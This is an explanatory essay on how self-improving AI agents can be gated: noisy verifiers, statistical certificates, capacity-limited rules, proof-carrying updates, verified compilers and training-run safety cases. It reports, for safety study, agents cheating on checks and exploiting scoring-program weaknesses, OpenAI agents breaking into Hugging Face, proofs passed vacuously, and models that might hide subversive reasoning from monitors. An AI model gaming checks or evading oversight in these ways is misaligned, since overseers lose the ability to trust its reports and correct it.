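Each signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the squared length of g* divided by the variance of the corresponding error. Suppose ρ is 1 and ηL is 0.2. The two noise terms, 1/SNR_G and 1/SNR_V, must then add up to less than 9. If the generator and verifier each contribute 5, the total is 10 and the condition fails. Halving the verifier's contribution lowers the total to 7.5, and the condition holds.

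Chojecki expects equal noise when a model grades its own answers, and he calls the resulting lack of progress the "Hallucination Barrier". A verifier that gives every attempt the same score produces no expected gain.

Chojecki advises strengthening the verifier rather than the generator, although both kinds of noise count equally in the inequality. The reason to focus on the verifier is practical, since a generator has to vary its attempts to find anything new, while a verifier can easily be made less noisy by running the code or averaging several judges. The inequality is a sufficient but not a necessary condition for improvement, so an agent that fails it may still improve. A smaller step can make up for a noisy verifier as long as ρ is positive.

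The assumption about b is the weak point when tests decide which changes to accept, because a test suite can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. The theory also assumes small steps through a smooth space, and rewriting a program doesn't fit that description, so the theory applies to the Darwin Gödel Machine only by analogy and provides no guarantee.

Experiments with coding agents fit the general idea. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) compares several self-training methods over three rounds on SWE-bench Verified. A method that rewarded agreement with the majority of a model's own answers gained 0.6 points in the first round but ended 0.8 points below the starting agent. Two self-play methods that did not check solutions by running them peaked in the second round and then declined. The paper's own method, which learns from records of the agent's past attempts, was 3.6 points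 above the starting agent after the first round, 5.8 after the second and 7.8 after the third. The methods differ in more than their verifiers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of noise in the verifier.

### Tests and review in everyday software work

Companies already accept large amounts of AI-written code after testing and review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Anthropic's engineers still direct and review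 the work. Not all of this code is self-modification, since a company's codebase contains much besides the model and its tools.

Human review does not always keep up with AI-written code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a firm that told its developers to double their output. The share of pull requests (proposed code changes) with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Late in the period, the firm began to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval. AI-written changes were about 56% larger than others and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge, but they merged at the same rate.

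*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-written pull requests get no review.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes the case for tests furthest, arguing that coding agents can replace human inspection. Its main evidence is that SWE-bench scores rose from under 2% to over 70% in roughly two years. This rise shows that agents have become much better at writing code that passes existing tests. But human reviewers are also meant to catch what the tests miss, and SWE-bench provides little evidence that agents can do this because it uses tests to decide what counts as correct.

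### When a wrong acceptance is cheap to undo

An archive of earlier versions limits the harm from accepting a bad change. If an agent overwrites its only copy, every later version inherits the damage, but if the old version is kept, a bad change wastes only its evaluation and a few attempts to build on it. The Darwin Gödel Machine can use such a loose entry rule because it is much less likely to build on weak agents. A new agent that solves 20% of its tasks has less than a tenth of the selection weight of a new agent that solves 50%.

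This protection works only if agents cannot alter the archive. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the rule for choosing parents fixed, so a broken agent cannot delete its predecessors. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes newer systems, including Hyperagents, that can modify their own procedure for making modifications. If an edit can also change how the system stores or restores old versions, accepting one bad edit can remove the means of undoing it.

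Restoring old code also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the airline agent from the first section starts cancelling bookings without asking, its operator can bring back the old prompt in seconds, but the passengers have lost their seats. Liu and colleagues ran their agents in isolated containers with no network access. They warn that if agents had access to production systems or outside services, unintended changes could spread in ways that are hard to audit or reverse.

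Finally, someone has to notice a fault before they can undo it. A harmful edit that leaves the score unchanged goes unnoticed. If the edit raises the score, as could happen when an agent cheats on a check, the agent gets more children than its rivals. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did cheat on a check in a separate experiment. Descendants inherit the fault along with any real improvements. By the time anyone finds it, they may have to either return to a clean version and lose months of useful changes, or trace the faulty code through every descendant and remove it by hand.

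## The case for statistical certificates of improvement

A statistical certificate is a compromise between accepting any higher score and requiring a proof of higher future utility. The gate accepts a change only if luck alone would rarely produce such a strong result. Wu and colleagues proposed this approach as Statistical Gödel Machines in October 2025 and have since revised it. Their method replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a test of whether the candidate has a higher average score than the incumbent on a stated distribution of tasks.

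Wu and colleagues limit the probability that the agent makes a false acceptance at any point in its history. Their definition of a false acceptance includes accepting a change that makes no difference. They limit errors over the whole history because even a low error rate per test adds up. If a test wrongly accepts 5% of useless changes, an agent that tries 100 useless changes will accept about five of them. If the tests are independent, it has a 99% chance of accepting at least one.

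### How the gate spends its error budget

The designer first sets a total error budget δ, such as 5%. Each test then follows the same steps:

1. The proposer suggests changes, and the system may screen them cheaply on development tasks.
2. The system chooses one candidate and freezes it, together with the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. The gate reserves an error level α_k for this test, the kth so far, before it sees any results.
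4. The candidate and the incumbent attempt the same freshly drawn tasks, and the gate compares their scores pair by pair.
5. If the evidence is strong enough for level α_k, the candidate becomes the incumbent. If not, the incumbent stays. The gate has spent α_k either way.

One schedule is α_k = δ/[k(k+1)], whose levels never add up to more than δ, however many tests there are. With δ at 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Failed tests count toward k, and restarting the system does not reset it. Otherwise the agent could keep testing a useless change until it passed by luck.

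Fresh tasks guard against the overfitting described in the first section. The agent cannot modify the evaluator, the test data, the test or the record of the budget. Wu and colleagues call these the "protected verification layer", and a change to any of them needs a separate argument.

### The guarantee and its proof

Let U(s) be the true average score of version s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain from candidate c_k over incumbent s_k is μ_k = U(c_k) − U(s_k), and a false acceptance is the adoption of a candidate with μ_k ≤ 0. A test is valid if, given everything that has happened so far, it accepts such a candidate with probability at most α_k. Wu and colleagues prove that if every test is valid and the levels add up to at most δ, the probability of ever making a false acceptance is at most δ. For levels set in advance, the proof takes one line:

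P(at least one false acceptance) ≤ Σ P(false acceptance at test k) ≤ Σ α_k ≤ δ

The first step holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The second follows from the validity of each test, and the third from the budget. The tests don't have to be independent, so an accepted change may influence every later proposal. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change raises U, so the incumbent's true score never falls.

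### A test based on betting

An ordinary significance test requires the tester to choose the sample size in advance, because checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first good one produces too many false acceptances. Wu and colleagues avoid this with an "anytime-valid" test, which allows the gate to check the results any number of times.

The test works like a series of bets that the candidate is better. The gate starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. For each pair of runs, X_i is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, and the gate stakes a fraction λ of its wealth. After n pairs its wealth is

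E_n = (1 + λX₁)(1 + λX₂) … (1 + λX_n)

If the candidate is no better, the bets do not make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. The gate accepts the candidate when wealth reaches 1/α_k.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and each task is either solved or not. Wealth rises by half when only the candidate solves a task, falls by half when only the incumbent does, and otherwise stays the same. At the 5% level, the required wealth is 20, which takes eight straight wins. At the tenth test in the schedule above, it is 2,200, which takes 19. The best fraction to stake depends on the unknown gain, so Wu and colleagues also allow a mixture of several fractions chosen beforehand.

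### What a certificate does not establish

The certificate covers one average score on one distribution of tasks. Unlike Schmidhuber's target theorem, it does not establish higher expected future utility. Wu and colleagues add that it does not limit catastrophic losses in rare cases or guarantee that the agent will find improvements. It also cannot correct a badly chosen objective or contaminated test data, and it may no longer apply if the tasks change.

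The certificate also applies only to the object tested. Suppose a system lowers its learning rate, trains a new model and certifies that the model is better. The certificate supports installing that model, but it does not show that the lower learning rate will produce better models. Testing that would require fresh training runs with both learning rates.

### The cost of small gains

The error budget makes later tests more expensive. At the tenth test, α is 0.05/110. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, the sample-size formula in the first section becomes

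n > (2/μ²) · (√ln 2,200 + √ln 5)² ≈ 32.7/μ²

Detecting a gain of ten percentage points therefore takes about 3,300 paired evaluations, and detecting one of two points takes about 82,000. Both figures are about 1.8 times what a single test at the 5% significance level would need.

A benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, and by this formula 500 pairs are enough to certify only a gain of about 26 points or more. The gate could draw the same tasks repeatedly to get more pairs, but the certificate would then cover only the average score on those 500 tasks, not on new ones. The test for a ten-point gain would also cost about $38,000 at the price Zhang and colleagues paid (about $350 for 60 tasks), which is more than their entire 80-iteration search cost.

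The formula gives a sufficient number of pairs, but fewer may be enough because it allows for very noisy comparisons. Two versions of an agent often succeed and fail on the same tasks, which makes their difference easier to measure. Suppose the candidate alone solves 15% of tasks, the incumbent alone solves 5%, and they tie on the rest. A test that counts wins and losses then needs roughly 350 pairs. If the shares are 6% and 4%, so that the gain is only two points, it needs roughly 4,300. A 500-task benchmark might therefore be enough to certify a large gain between similar versions, but it is far too small to certify the gains of a few points that are common in a mature system.

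### Wu and colleagues' experiments

Wu and colleagues compared their gate with two simpler ones. One accepts any candidate that passes a short screening test. The other also requires a betting test, but runs each one at the 5% level, with no total budget. The table gives averages over 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each.

| Experiment | Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Final utility | Paired evaluations per run |
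|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical integration | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Numerical integration | 5% per test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Numerical integration | 5% in total | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Synthetic, largest gain 0.25 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 1.303 | 5,960 |
| Synthetic, largest gain 0.25 | 5% in total | 0.15% | 1.254 | 7,135 |
| Synthetic, largest gain 0.10 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 0.121 | 6,524 |
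| Synthetic, largest gain 0.10 | 5% in total | 0.15% | 0.031 | 6,737 |

In the first experiment, the agent adjusts how finely an integration routine divides an interval, and utility is the share of 36 problems solved accurately enough. Certificates removed the false acceptances and raised final utility by about two points, but required the 8.9-fold increase in evaluations mentioned in the first section. The test at 5% each time did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations, so this experiment supports certificates but not the total budget. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate answers, screening also made no false acceptances, and certificates tripled the number of evaluations for no benefit.

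The synthetic experiments used a mixture of useful, useless and harmful candidate changes. The total budget reduced false acceptances but also lowered final utility. With a largest gain of 0.10, the gate with a total budget accepted 0.32 useful changes per run, compared with 1.30 for the gate without one. Almost all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect. If useless changes are harmless and the agent can restore old versions, preventing these errors doesn't seem worth the lost utility. The total budget makes more sense when accepting a single harmful change would do serious damage.

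Part of the loss came from the betting test that Wu and colleagues used, which was poor at detecting gains of 0.10. At the tenth test, with at most 512 pairs, it had a 4.6% chance of accepting a gain of that size. A better test would not have solved the problem, because they calculate that no test at the same error level could have had more than a 14.6% chance.

They also tried the full procedure on a real learning system, an image classifier trained on 100 ImageNet categories. In each of two rounds, the system trained three copies of the incumbent at different learning rates, chose the best and compared it with the incumbent on 25,000 randomly drawn images. In the first round, the candidate alone was right on 3,941 images and the incumbent alone on 954, so the gate accepted the candidate. The second candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development images, but on the fresh draws it alone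 was right on 401 and the incumbent alone on 405, so the gate rejected it. Each test took about 32 seconds, compared with about four hours of training in total. Certificates are quick to produce in such cases because classifying an image takes almost no time, whereas a coding agent may work on a single task for many minutes.

Two decisions can show that the procedure works, but they are too few to estimate how often it makes mistakes. In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues also stop counting some of their earlier learning results as certified improvements. One was an average gain of 2.35 points in image classification over 25 paired training runs, but its lower confidence bounds were below zero.

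### Limiting errors per candidate

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) argues for a 5% betting test on each candidate, with no total error budget. In the experiments, small language models revised their own prompts for school mathematics problems, and every round tested the revisions on the same 40 problems. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a real improvement. A gate that accepted any higher score also accepted many other changes, and 30% to 42% of its acceptances brought no gain on 120 separate problems. The betting test accepted only the real improvement.

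In a second experiment, no large improvement was available. The simple gate still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. The betting test accepted fewer than one change per run. ZayxShawn also tried a correction for repeated testing across rounds, which missed the real improvement entirely when the error level was 1%.

These results are good evidence against the simple gate, but they depend on unusually large gains. Removing the harmful instruction raised accuracy by 57 to 74 points, so 40 problems were enough to detect the improvement. With a milder instruction, whose removal was worth 18 points, accuracy rose by 14 points under the betting test. ZayxShawn also reused the same problems for every candidate, while Wu and colleagues' theorem requires fresh draws. The guarantee in *PACE* covers each candidate separately, and the effect of reuse over a whole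 run remains an empirical question.

### Small losses that add up

Similar problems arise when a company updates a medical prediction model. Wu and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by Feng, Emerson and Simon with much of the groundwork. It examined "bio-creep", the gradual decline in performance that can occur when a rule allows each update to be slightly worse than the current model. If each update may lose one point, 20 updates could lose 20 points. Feng and colleagues studied comparing updates with earlier approved models, and ways to limit the probability of approving any bad update. They also noticed that approvals become harder to obtain as the error budget runs out.

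Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on Wu and colleagues' gate but allows a small loss, which exposes it to the same kind of decline. Sengupta also subtracts a correction from the measured gain, because a deployed change can alter the data on which the agent is later judged. The correction requires a known limit on that effect, and Sengupta does not prove that the whole arrangement is safe. Sengupta left this gate out of the system's live tests on 52 SWE-bench Verified tasks because it took too long, so the reported gains of four and five tasks are not evidence for the gate.

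### The two-gate rule

A designer can avoid drawing new data for every test by limiting what the agent can become. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, an earlier version of *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, propose a rule with two conditions:

- The candidate's error on a validation set is lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ.
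- The candidate belongs to a family of predictors, chosen in advance, whose capacity is at most K.

Capacity here is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. A family with a high capacity can fit almost any data, including noise. Limiting capacity lets us find a margin ε such that, with high probability, validation error is within ε of true error for every predictor in the family at once. The candidate's true error is then at most ε above its validation error, and the incumbent's is at most ε below. Since the candidate's validation error is lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ, its true error is lower by at least τ.

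This guarantee does not weaken as the number of edits grows, so the agent can reuse one validation set without each edit using up part of the allowed error probability. The designer must choose the family and the thresholds before looking at the validation data. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the rule accepted a few early edits and then stopped, and it achieved a lower test loss than policies that kept making the model more complex.

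The capacity limit also addresses the utility-learning tension from the first section, which Wu and colleagues' certificate leaves open. An agent that becomes too flexible can no longer learn reliably from limited data. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps a general guarantee that it can learn only if the capacity of everything it can turn into stays below a fixed limit.

But the validation set has to be large. The margin ε is roughly proportional to √(K/n), where K is the capacity and n is the number of validation examples. Ignoring constant factors, a capacity of 1,000 and a margin of two percentage points would require about 2.5 million examples. It is also hard to see how a designer would choose a useful K for an agent that rewrites the prompts and tools around a large language model.

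### Protecting tasks the agent already solves

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, use "Two-Gate" for a different rule. A harness is the software around a language model, and a change to it may fix some failures but break tasks that used to work. Their rule requires a minimum gain from tasks the current harness fails and sets a maximum average change, δ, on tasks it already solves. After allowing for measurement error, the gain must outweigh the maximum possible loss. Like Wu and colleagues, they divide an error budget among the steps so that the guaranteed gains accumulate with high probability.

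This caution creates a performance ceiling. If tasks simply pass or fail and δ is ten points, an agent that already solves 91% of its tasks cannot pass the gate, even with perfect measurement, because fixing every remaining failure would not offset the possible losses assumed in the rule. Cai and colleagues therefore offer a second rule, based on the candidate's measured losses, that can accept improvements above the ceiling.

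A related gate was tested on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems. Only two of 288 proposed changes passed validation on 48 tasks. A re-examination of three promising candidates confirmed that one rejected change would have raised the success rate by at least 5.6 points on a separate set of 56 tasks. The gate had rejected it because there was too little validation data. Its estimated gain from failed tasks was 14.6 points, but the lower confidence bound was 3.8, below the required 5.

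### Whether a gate can keep accepting changes forever

If useless candidates keep arriving at a gate with a fixed false-acceptance rate, the expected number of errors grows without limit, so the rate has to shrink over time to keep total risk low. Wu and colleagues prove that if the rates shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and the strength of evidence from each test has a fixed upper limit, the agent will eventually stop accepting changes.

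Any test result is at most C times as likely with the candidate's real gain as with no gain, where C is the limit on evidence. A test that accepts a useless change with probability at most α_k therefore accepts a useful one with probability at most Cα_k. The expected number of acceptances over the agent's lifetime is at most Cδ, which is finite. This bound matters little in practice, because C can be as large as 2⁵¹² when each test uses 512 win-or-loss comparisons.

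Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies the same conflict for gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe. The gate should have a finite total of false-acceptance rates and an infinite total of true-acceptance rates, so that it never stops accepting safe changes. For gates whose evidence for safe and unsafe changes overlaps, Scrivens proves that if the false-acceptance rate falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ, with p greater than 1, the true-acceptance rates also have a finite total. This theorem does not apply to some slower schedules, but a second result limits what any classifier can accept in a finite time.

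In one example, the average evidence for safe changes is one standard deviation above that for unsafe changes. Over a million steps with a total risk budget of 1, the gate's true-acceptance rates add up to at most 87. Scrivens's companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), reports separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 in three physical systems. At 0.091, the same formula gives a limit of about 1.6. Scrivens's work is a single-author preprint, but the basic trade-off follows from standard results about hypothesis tests.

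Both arguments assume that the evidence available at each step has limited strength. A gate can avoid their conclusions by running larger tests over time. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gain, the formula above requires about 3,300 pairs at the tenth test and 5,800 at the thousandth, a modest increase. Wu and colleagues mention that sharing evidence between tests might also work, if it can be justified statistically. Restarting the error budget would lose the lifetime guarantee.

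Larger tests would let a gate limit total risk and keep accepting changes, as long as worthwhile gains kept appearing. But on a fixed score between 0 and 1, an agent can gain 0.1 at most ten times. Later gains have to be smaller, and under Wu and colleagues' formula, halving the gain quadruples the number of pairs required. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the resources needed to validate further improvement grow without limit as the score approaches its maximum. An agent could move to harder tasks to make room for larger gains, but the guarantee that its true score never falls applies only while the objective stays the same.

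Scrivens's preferred solution is a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe, since a sound proof uses none of the error budget. One such gate accepts new model weights only if they stay within a calculated distance of weights already known to be safe. In a test on the language model GPT-2, all 50 sampled changes within that distance met the safety limit, although the calculation relied on an estimate of how sensitive the model is to changes in its weights. Even an exact calculation would prove only that the new weights are safe, so the agent would still need another way to tell whether they are better.

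## The case for restricting changes and proving narrower properties

Scrivens's gate for GPT-2 established that new weights were safe, but not whether they were better. Some designers want every self-modifying system to separate these two questions. They would choose a property that all versions must have, put some parts of the system out of the agent's reach, and accept a change only with a machine-checked proof that the new version still has the property. They could then use a separate, weaker test to judge whether the change is useful.

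The airline agent from the first section shows why such a proof can be feasible when a proof of higher utility is not. Suppose the function that cancels bookings runs only if the log contains the customer's confirmation for that booking. A proof that the agent never cancels without a logged confirmation only has to describe the code around that function. It needs no assumptions about what customers ask or how the language model responds, so it stays valid for every prompt the agent might write for itself. But it fails if the agent can edit the function, forge log entries or reach the database by another route, so the proof depends on limits on what the agent may change.

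### Proof-carrying updates

In a proof-carrying update, the proposer submits a change and a proof that the changed system has the required property. A checker confirms that each line of the proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, and that the last line states the property for this exact change. The name comes from proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s for running programs from untrusted sources.

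Finding the proof may take a long search with many dead ends, but the checker reads only the finished proof. If the checker works and the axioms describe the system correctly, a careless or hostile proposer can waste the checker's time but cannot get a false claim accepted. Schmidhuber's design has the same protection, but its proof searcher has to prove a far harder theorem.

Lu mentions a case with very short proofs, the equality of two circuits built from XOR, an operation that returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Suppose an agent uses a routine that computes (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₂ ⊕ x₃) ⊕ (x₃ ⊕ x₄), where ⊕ means XOR, and proposes to replace it with x₁ ⊕ x₄. The checker can proceed as follows:

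1. It counts how often each input appears. In the old routine, x₁ and x₄ appear once, and x₂ and x₃ appear twice.
2. It writes 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even count, because a bit XORed with itself gives 0. Both routines yield the list 1, 0, 0, 1.
3. The lists match, so the routines agree on all 16 possible inputs. If the lists differed in one place, setting that input to 1 and the others to 0 would expose the difference.

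The agent can safely adopt the new routine, which needs one operation instead of five and changes nothing else. For a routine with 64 inputs, the lists have 64 entries, but testing every combination of inputs at a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

Testing only some inputs takes little computation but can miss a fault. In another of Lu's examples, a function looks up an item in a list of three and should return a default value for any index outside the list. One repair handles indices that are too high but not negative ones. It passes tests at 0, 2, 3 and 4, but at −1 it returns the last item instead of the default. A check of all eight indices in the specification rejects this repair.

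Most software has no shortcut as simple as comparing two lists. Lu also shows that if every true claim in some hard families had a short, quickly checkable certificate, then two complexity classes that most computer scientists believe to be different would be equal. Checking a proof is quick relative to its length, but some proofs may be very long.

### A compiler that compiles itself

Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, have long taken part in their own improvement, because many of them compile their own source code. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, by a developer of the verified compiler Fiat Cryptography, proposes a self-compiling compiler as a test case for safe self-improvement. Compilers suit this purpose because correctness has a clear definition: the output program must behave as the source program does.

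The argument for a chain of self-compilations has four steps:

1. A machine-checked theorem states that the compiler preserves the behaviour of every program it translates.
2. The compiler is a program too, so the theorem applies when it translates its own source code. The new executable behaves as that source code does.
3. The source code describes a correct compiler, so the new executable is a correct compiler.
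4. The new executable can translate the source code again, and the same argument applies. By induction, the executable is correct after any number of rounds.

One proof therefore covers a chain of any length, as long as the source code stays the same. An agent that writes new source code, for example to add an optimisation, needs a new proof, but the rules of deduction, the checker and the definition of correctness can all stay the same. No version has to prove that its successor's logic is sound, which Löb's theorem would make difficult.

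An ordinary compiler soon stops gaining from compiling itself. Once it has translated its own source code with its own methods, another round applies the same function to the same input and produces the same executable. The proposed compiler would instead search large spaces of alternative programs, using many processors in parallel. With a time limit on the search, a faster version could examine more alternatives and might find a faster successor. Earlier verified compilers do much less searching. CakeML can compile itself with a proof, but CompCert cannot, because it translates C and is written in another language.

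The hazard such a proof addresses is also old. In 1984 Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to a certain program, and adds the code that does this to every new version of itself that it compiles. Its author can then restore the compiler's original source code, so that no source code reveals the backdoor. A compiler with a correctness proof cannot do this, because the program with the backdoor would behave differently from its source. But the proof must cover the executable that starts the chain of compilers, because if an untrusted compiler produced that executable, it could have added a backdoor.

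### How well AI systems write proofs

Such a gate is practical only if the proposer can supply the proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether language models could turn formal specifications into programs with proofs of correctness. The success rate was 82.2% in Dafny, a language with a built-in automatic verifier, 44.2% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 26.8% in Lean. On a set of numerical routines in Lean, the models together solved only 7.6%. The paper attributes the low Lean results mainly to training on mathematics rather than code. Proofs in Verus must also handle machine details, such as numbers that grow too large for their storage.

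Progress has been fast on the easier task of adding missing proof annotations to existing Dafny programs. The best model solved 68% of the programs in June 2024 and 89% by September 2025, and 96% were solved by at least one model. *A benchmark for vericoding* used Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, which have since been replaced, so current rates are probably higher. Even so, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a wide gap between performance on mathematics and on code. The leading provers exceed 90% on miniF2F, a set of olympiad-level mathematical statements, while verified programming in Lean still has much room for improvement.

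A low success rate makes self-improvement slower but not less safe, since the gate rejects any change that lacks a proof. But a proposer could pass the verifier without proving anything of interest. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a paper on language models that write verified code, cites the Dafny manual on three attributes that make this possible. They let a programmer assume a statement without proof, switch off verification for part of a program, or leave part of it to code outside Dafny. The gate therefore has to reject these attributes or require a person to approve each assumption.

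### Better search and wider permission

Limits on what an agent may edit also limit what it can achieve, so designers will sometimes want to relax them. Lu's program-repair experiment, mentioned in the first section, separates the effect of relaxing a limit from the effect of searching better within it.

Each program in the experiment takes eight inputs of 0 or 1 and combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one output remains. Each of the seven operations can be AND, OR or XOR, and the starting program uses only AND. The repair procedure has to find a program that matches a table of target outputs for all 256 input combinations. It has no direct access to the table and can only submit candidates to a checker.

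One version of the procedure submits candidates in a fixed order. The other collects counterexamples, the inputs on which earlier candidates failed, and skips every candidate that gets one of them wrong. Lu ran both on every reachable target, with 16 different orderings:

| Operations the procedure may change | Repairs it can reach | Average checker calls, fixed order | Average checker calls, with counterexamples |
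|---|---|---|---|
| The four nearest the inputs | 81 | 41 | 5.56 |
| All seven | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.42 |

With all seven operations open to change, the version with counterexamples never needed more than 35 calls. Lu also proves that using counterexamples cannot make a reachable repair unreachable, because a correct program gives the right output on every input and so is never ruled out by a true counterexample. Counterexamples reduce total computation less than they reduce calls, because the procedure still has to examine each candidate before skipping it.

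Lu proves that no program reachable under the old permission, which requires the final operation to remain AND, can compute "the first four inputs are all 1, or the last four are all 1". Suppose the first four inputs are 1 and the last four are 0. The correct output is 1. But AND, OR and XOR all return 0 when both their inputs are 0, so the half of the program that reads the last four inputs returns 0, and so does the final AND. The wider permission makes the repair easy because it allows the final operation to be changed to OR.

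Paired runs are good evidence that one search procedure is faster than another, but showing that the old permission ruled out this repair required a proof about every permitted program. No number of failed runs could have shown it. The proof does not show that wider permission makes the agent more effective. Wider permission also gives the agent more candidates to search, so an agent with a small budget may solve fewer tasks.

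The distinction matters for safety because a designer may have approved the old permission on the grounds that nothing within it could do harm. That argument still holds under a better search method if it covered every permitted program, but not if the designer was relying on the agent's failure to find the dangerous ones. Widening the permission always requires extending the argument to the new programs. Lu similarly requires that when an agent replaces its checker, someone must show afresh that the new checker accepts only correct work.

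The experiment used no language model, and its checker could be perfect because it compared whole tables. Moser and colleagues prove more generally that exhaustive checking yields a sound gate for a bounded score if the list of proposals is finite and known. Real software has neither complete tables nor short lists of proposals, so the distinction carries over more easily than the numerical results.

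### What the specification leaves out

The main objection to this approach is that a proof covers only what someone thought to specify. For example, a proof might show that an airline's agent cancels a booking only when the log contains a "yes" from the customer. If the customer misunderstood the question, the agent can satisfy that property and still cancel a seat the customer wanted.

The compiler essay gives subtler examples from computer security. Suppose the specification of an email server lets it list a user's messages in any order. The server could meet the specification and still return the messages in an order that reveals something about another person's inbox. Even if the designer fixes the order, the server's response time may reveal the same secret. A compiler that serves many customers has the same problem, because its specification must allow many different outputs for it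 to invent new optimisations.

The essay's remedy is to write a "menu" of behaviours, each fully determined and known to be safe, and let the system choose one. The developer of this approach has used a related method to prove that compilers do not introduce timing leaks. The method works only against kinds of danger that someone has already identified, and an agent that searches hard for higher scores is more likely than a human programmer to end up exploiting one that nobody has thought of.

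A proof can also rely on a description that differs from the actual system. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system that must pass a fixed set of checks before each release. A machine-checked proof shows that no action can bypass the system's controls, but only in a model of the system. The checker must also reject deliberately broken models, which guards against a checker that approves everything.

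Defenders of the approach can accept all of this and still argue that a proved minimum is worth having. Their argument is most convincing for properties that protect the other gates. If the agent provably cannot alter the test data, the error budget or the archive of old versions, then statistical certificates remain valid and bad changes can be reversed. These properties concern access to particular files and functions, so they are far easier to specify than good behaviour.

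*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent with limits of this sort, though without proofs. The agent can rewrite much of its own software, but a fixed kernel rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a kernel file. The agent cannot read the hidden test data or the scoring programs, and a self-modification with a suspiciously large gain waits for review. Although the agent could not edit the scoring programs, two of them had weaknesses that it could exploit for a full iteration before the operator fixed them.

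### Safety cases for training runs

Much of what developers want to know about an advanced AI model has no formal specification. A safety case is a looser form of the proof-carrying update. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. As with a proof-carrying update, the people who want to make a change must supply the argument, and they cannot make the change until someone has checked it.

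On 29 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training runs. The proposal covers reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for successful attempts. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, lists its three pillars: training the model to act as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, on the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case before training, and that each could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

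People have to judge such an argument, because no program can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024. It considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible and aimed instead for a clear argument, ideally with a limit on the probability of catastrophe. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes OpenAI's list of measures but doubts that carrying them all out would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. His doubt is reasonable, because listing precautions does not show that they are enough.

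By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) could report that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from there to public release. It had also engaged outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
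- Demanding tests do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The assessors can test each claim, but the claims are not independent. If models could hide the reasoning behind subversion, finding no subversion during internal use would be weak evidence that there was none.

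## How strong an oracle each question needs

Unlike the claims in a safety case, many questions about programs can be stated exactly in formal terms. For many of these questions, though, no automatic checker always finishes with the right answer. Logicians rank such questions by how strong an oracle they need, and questions about future utility do not always need a stronger one than questions about correctness.

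### Questions a program can confirm, refute or settle

If a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm this. If it is still running after a billion steps, it could halt later or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever halts.

Questions about programs fall into four groups:

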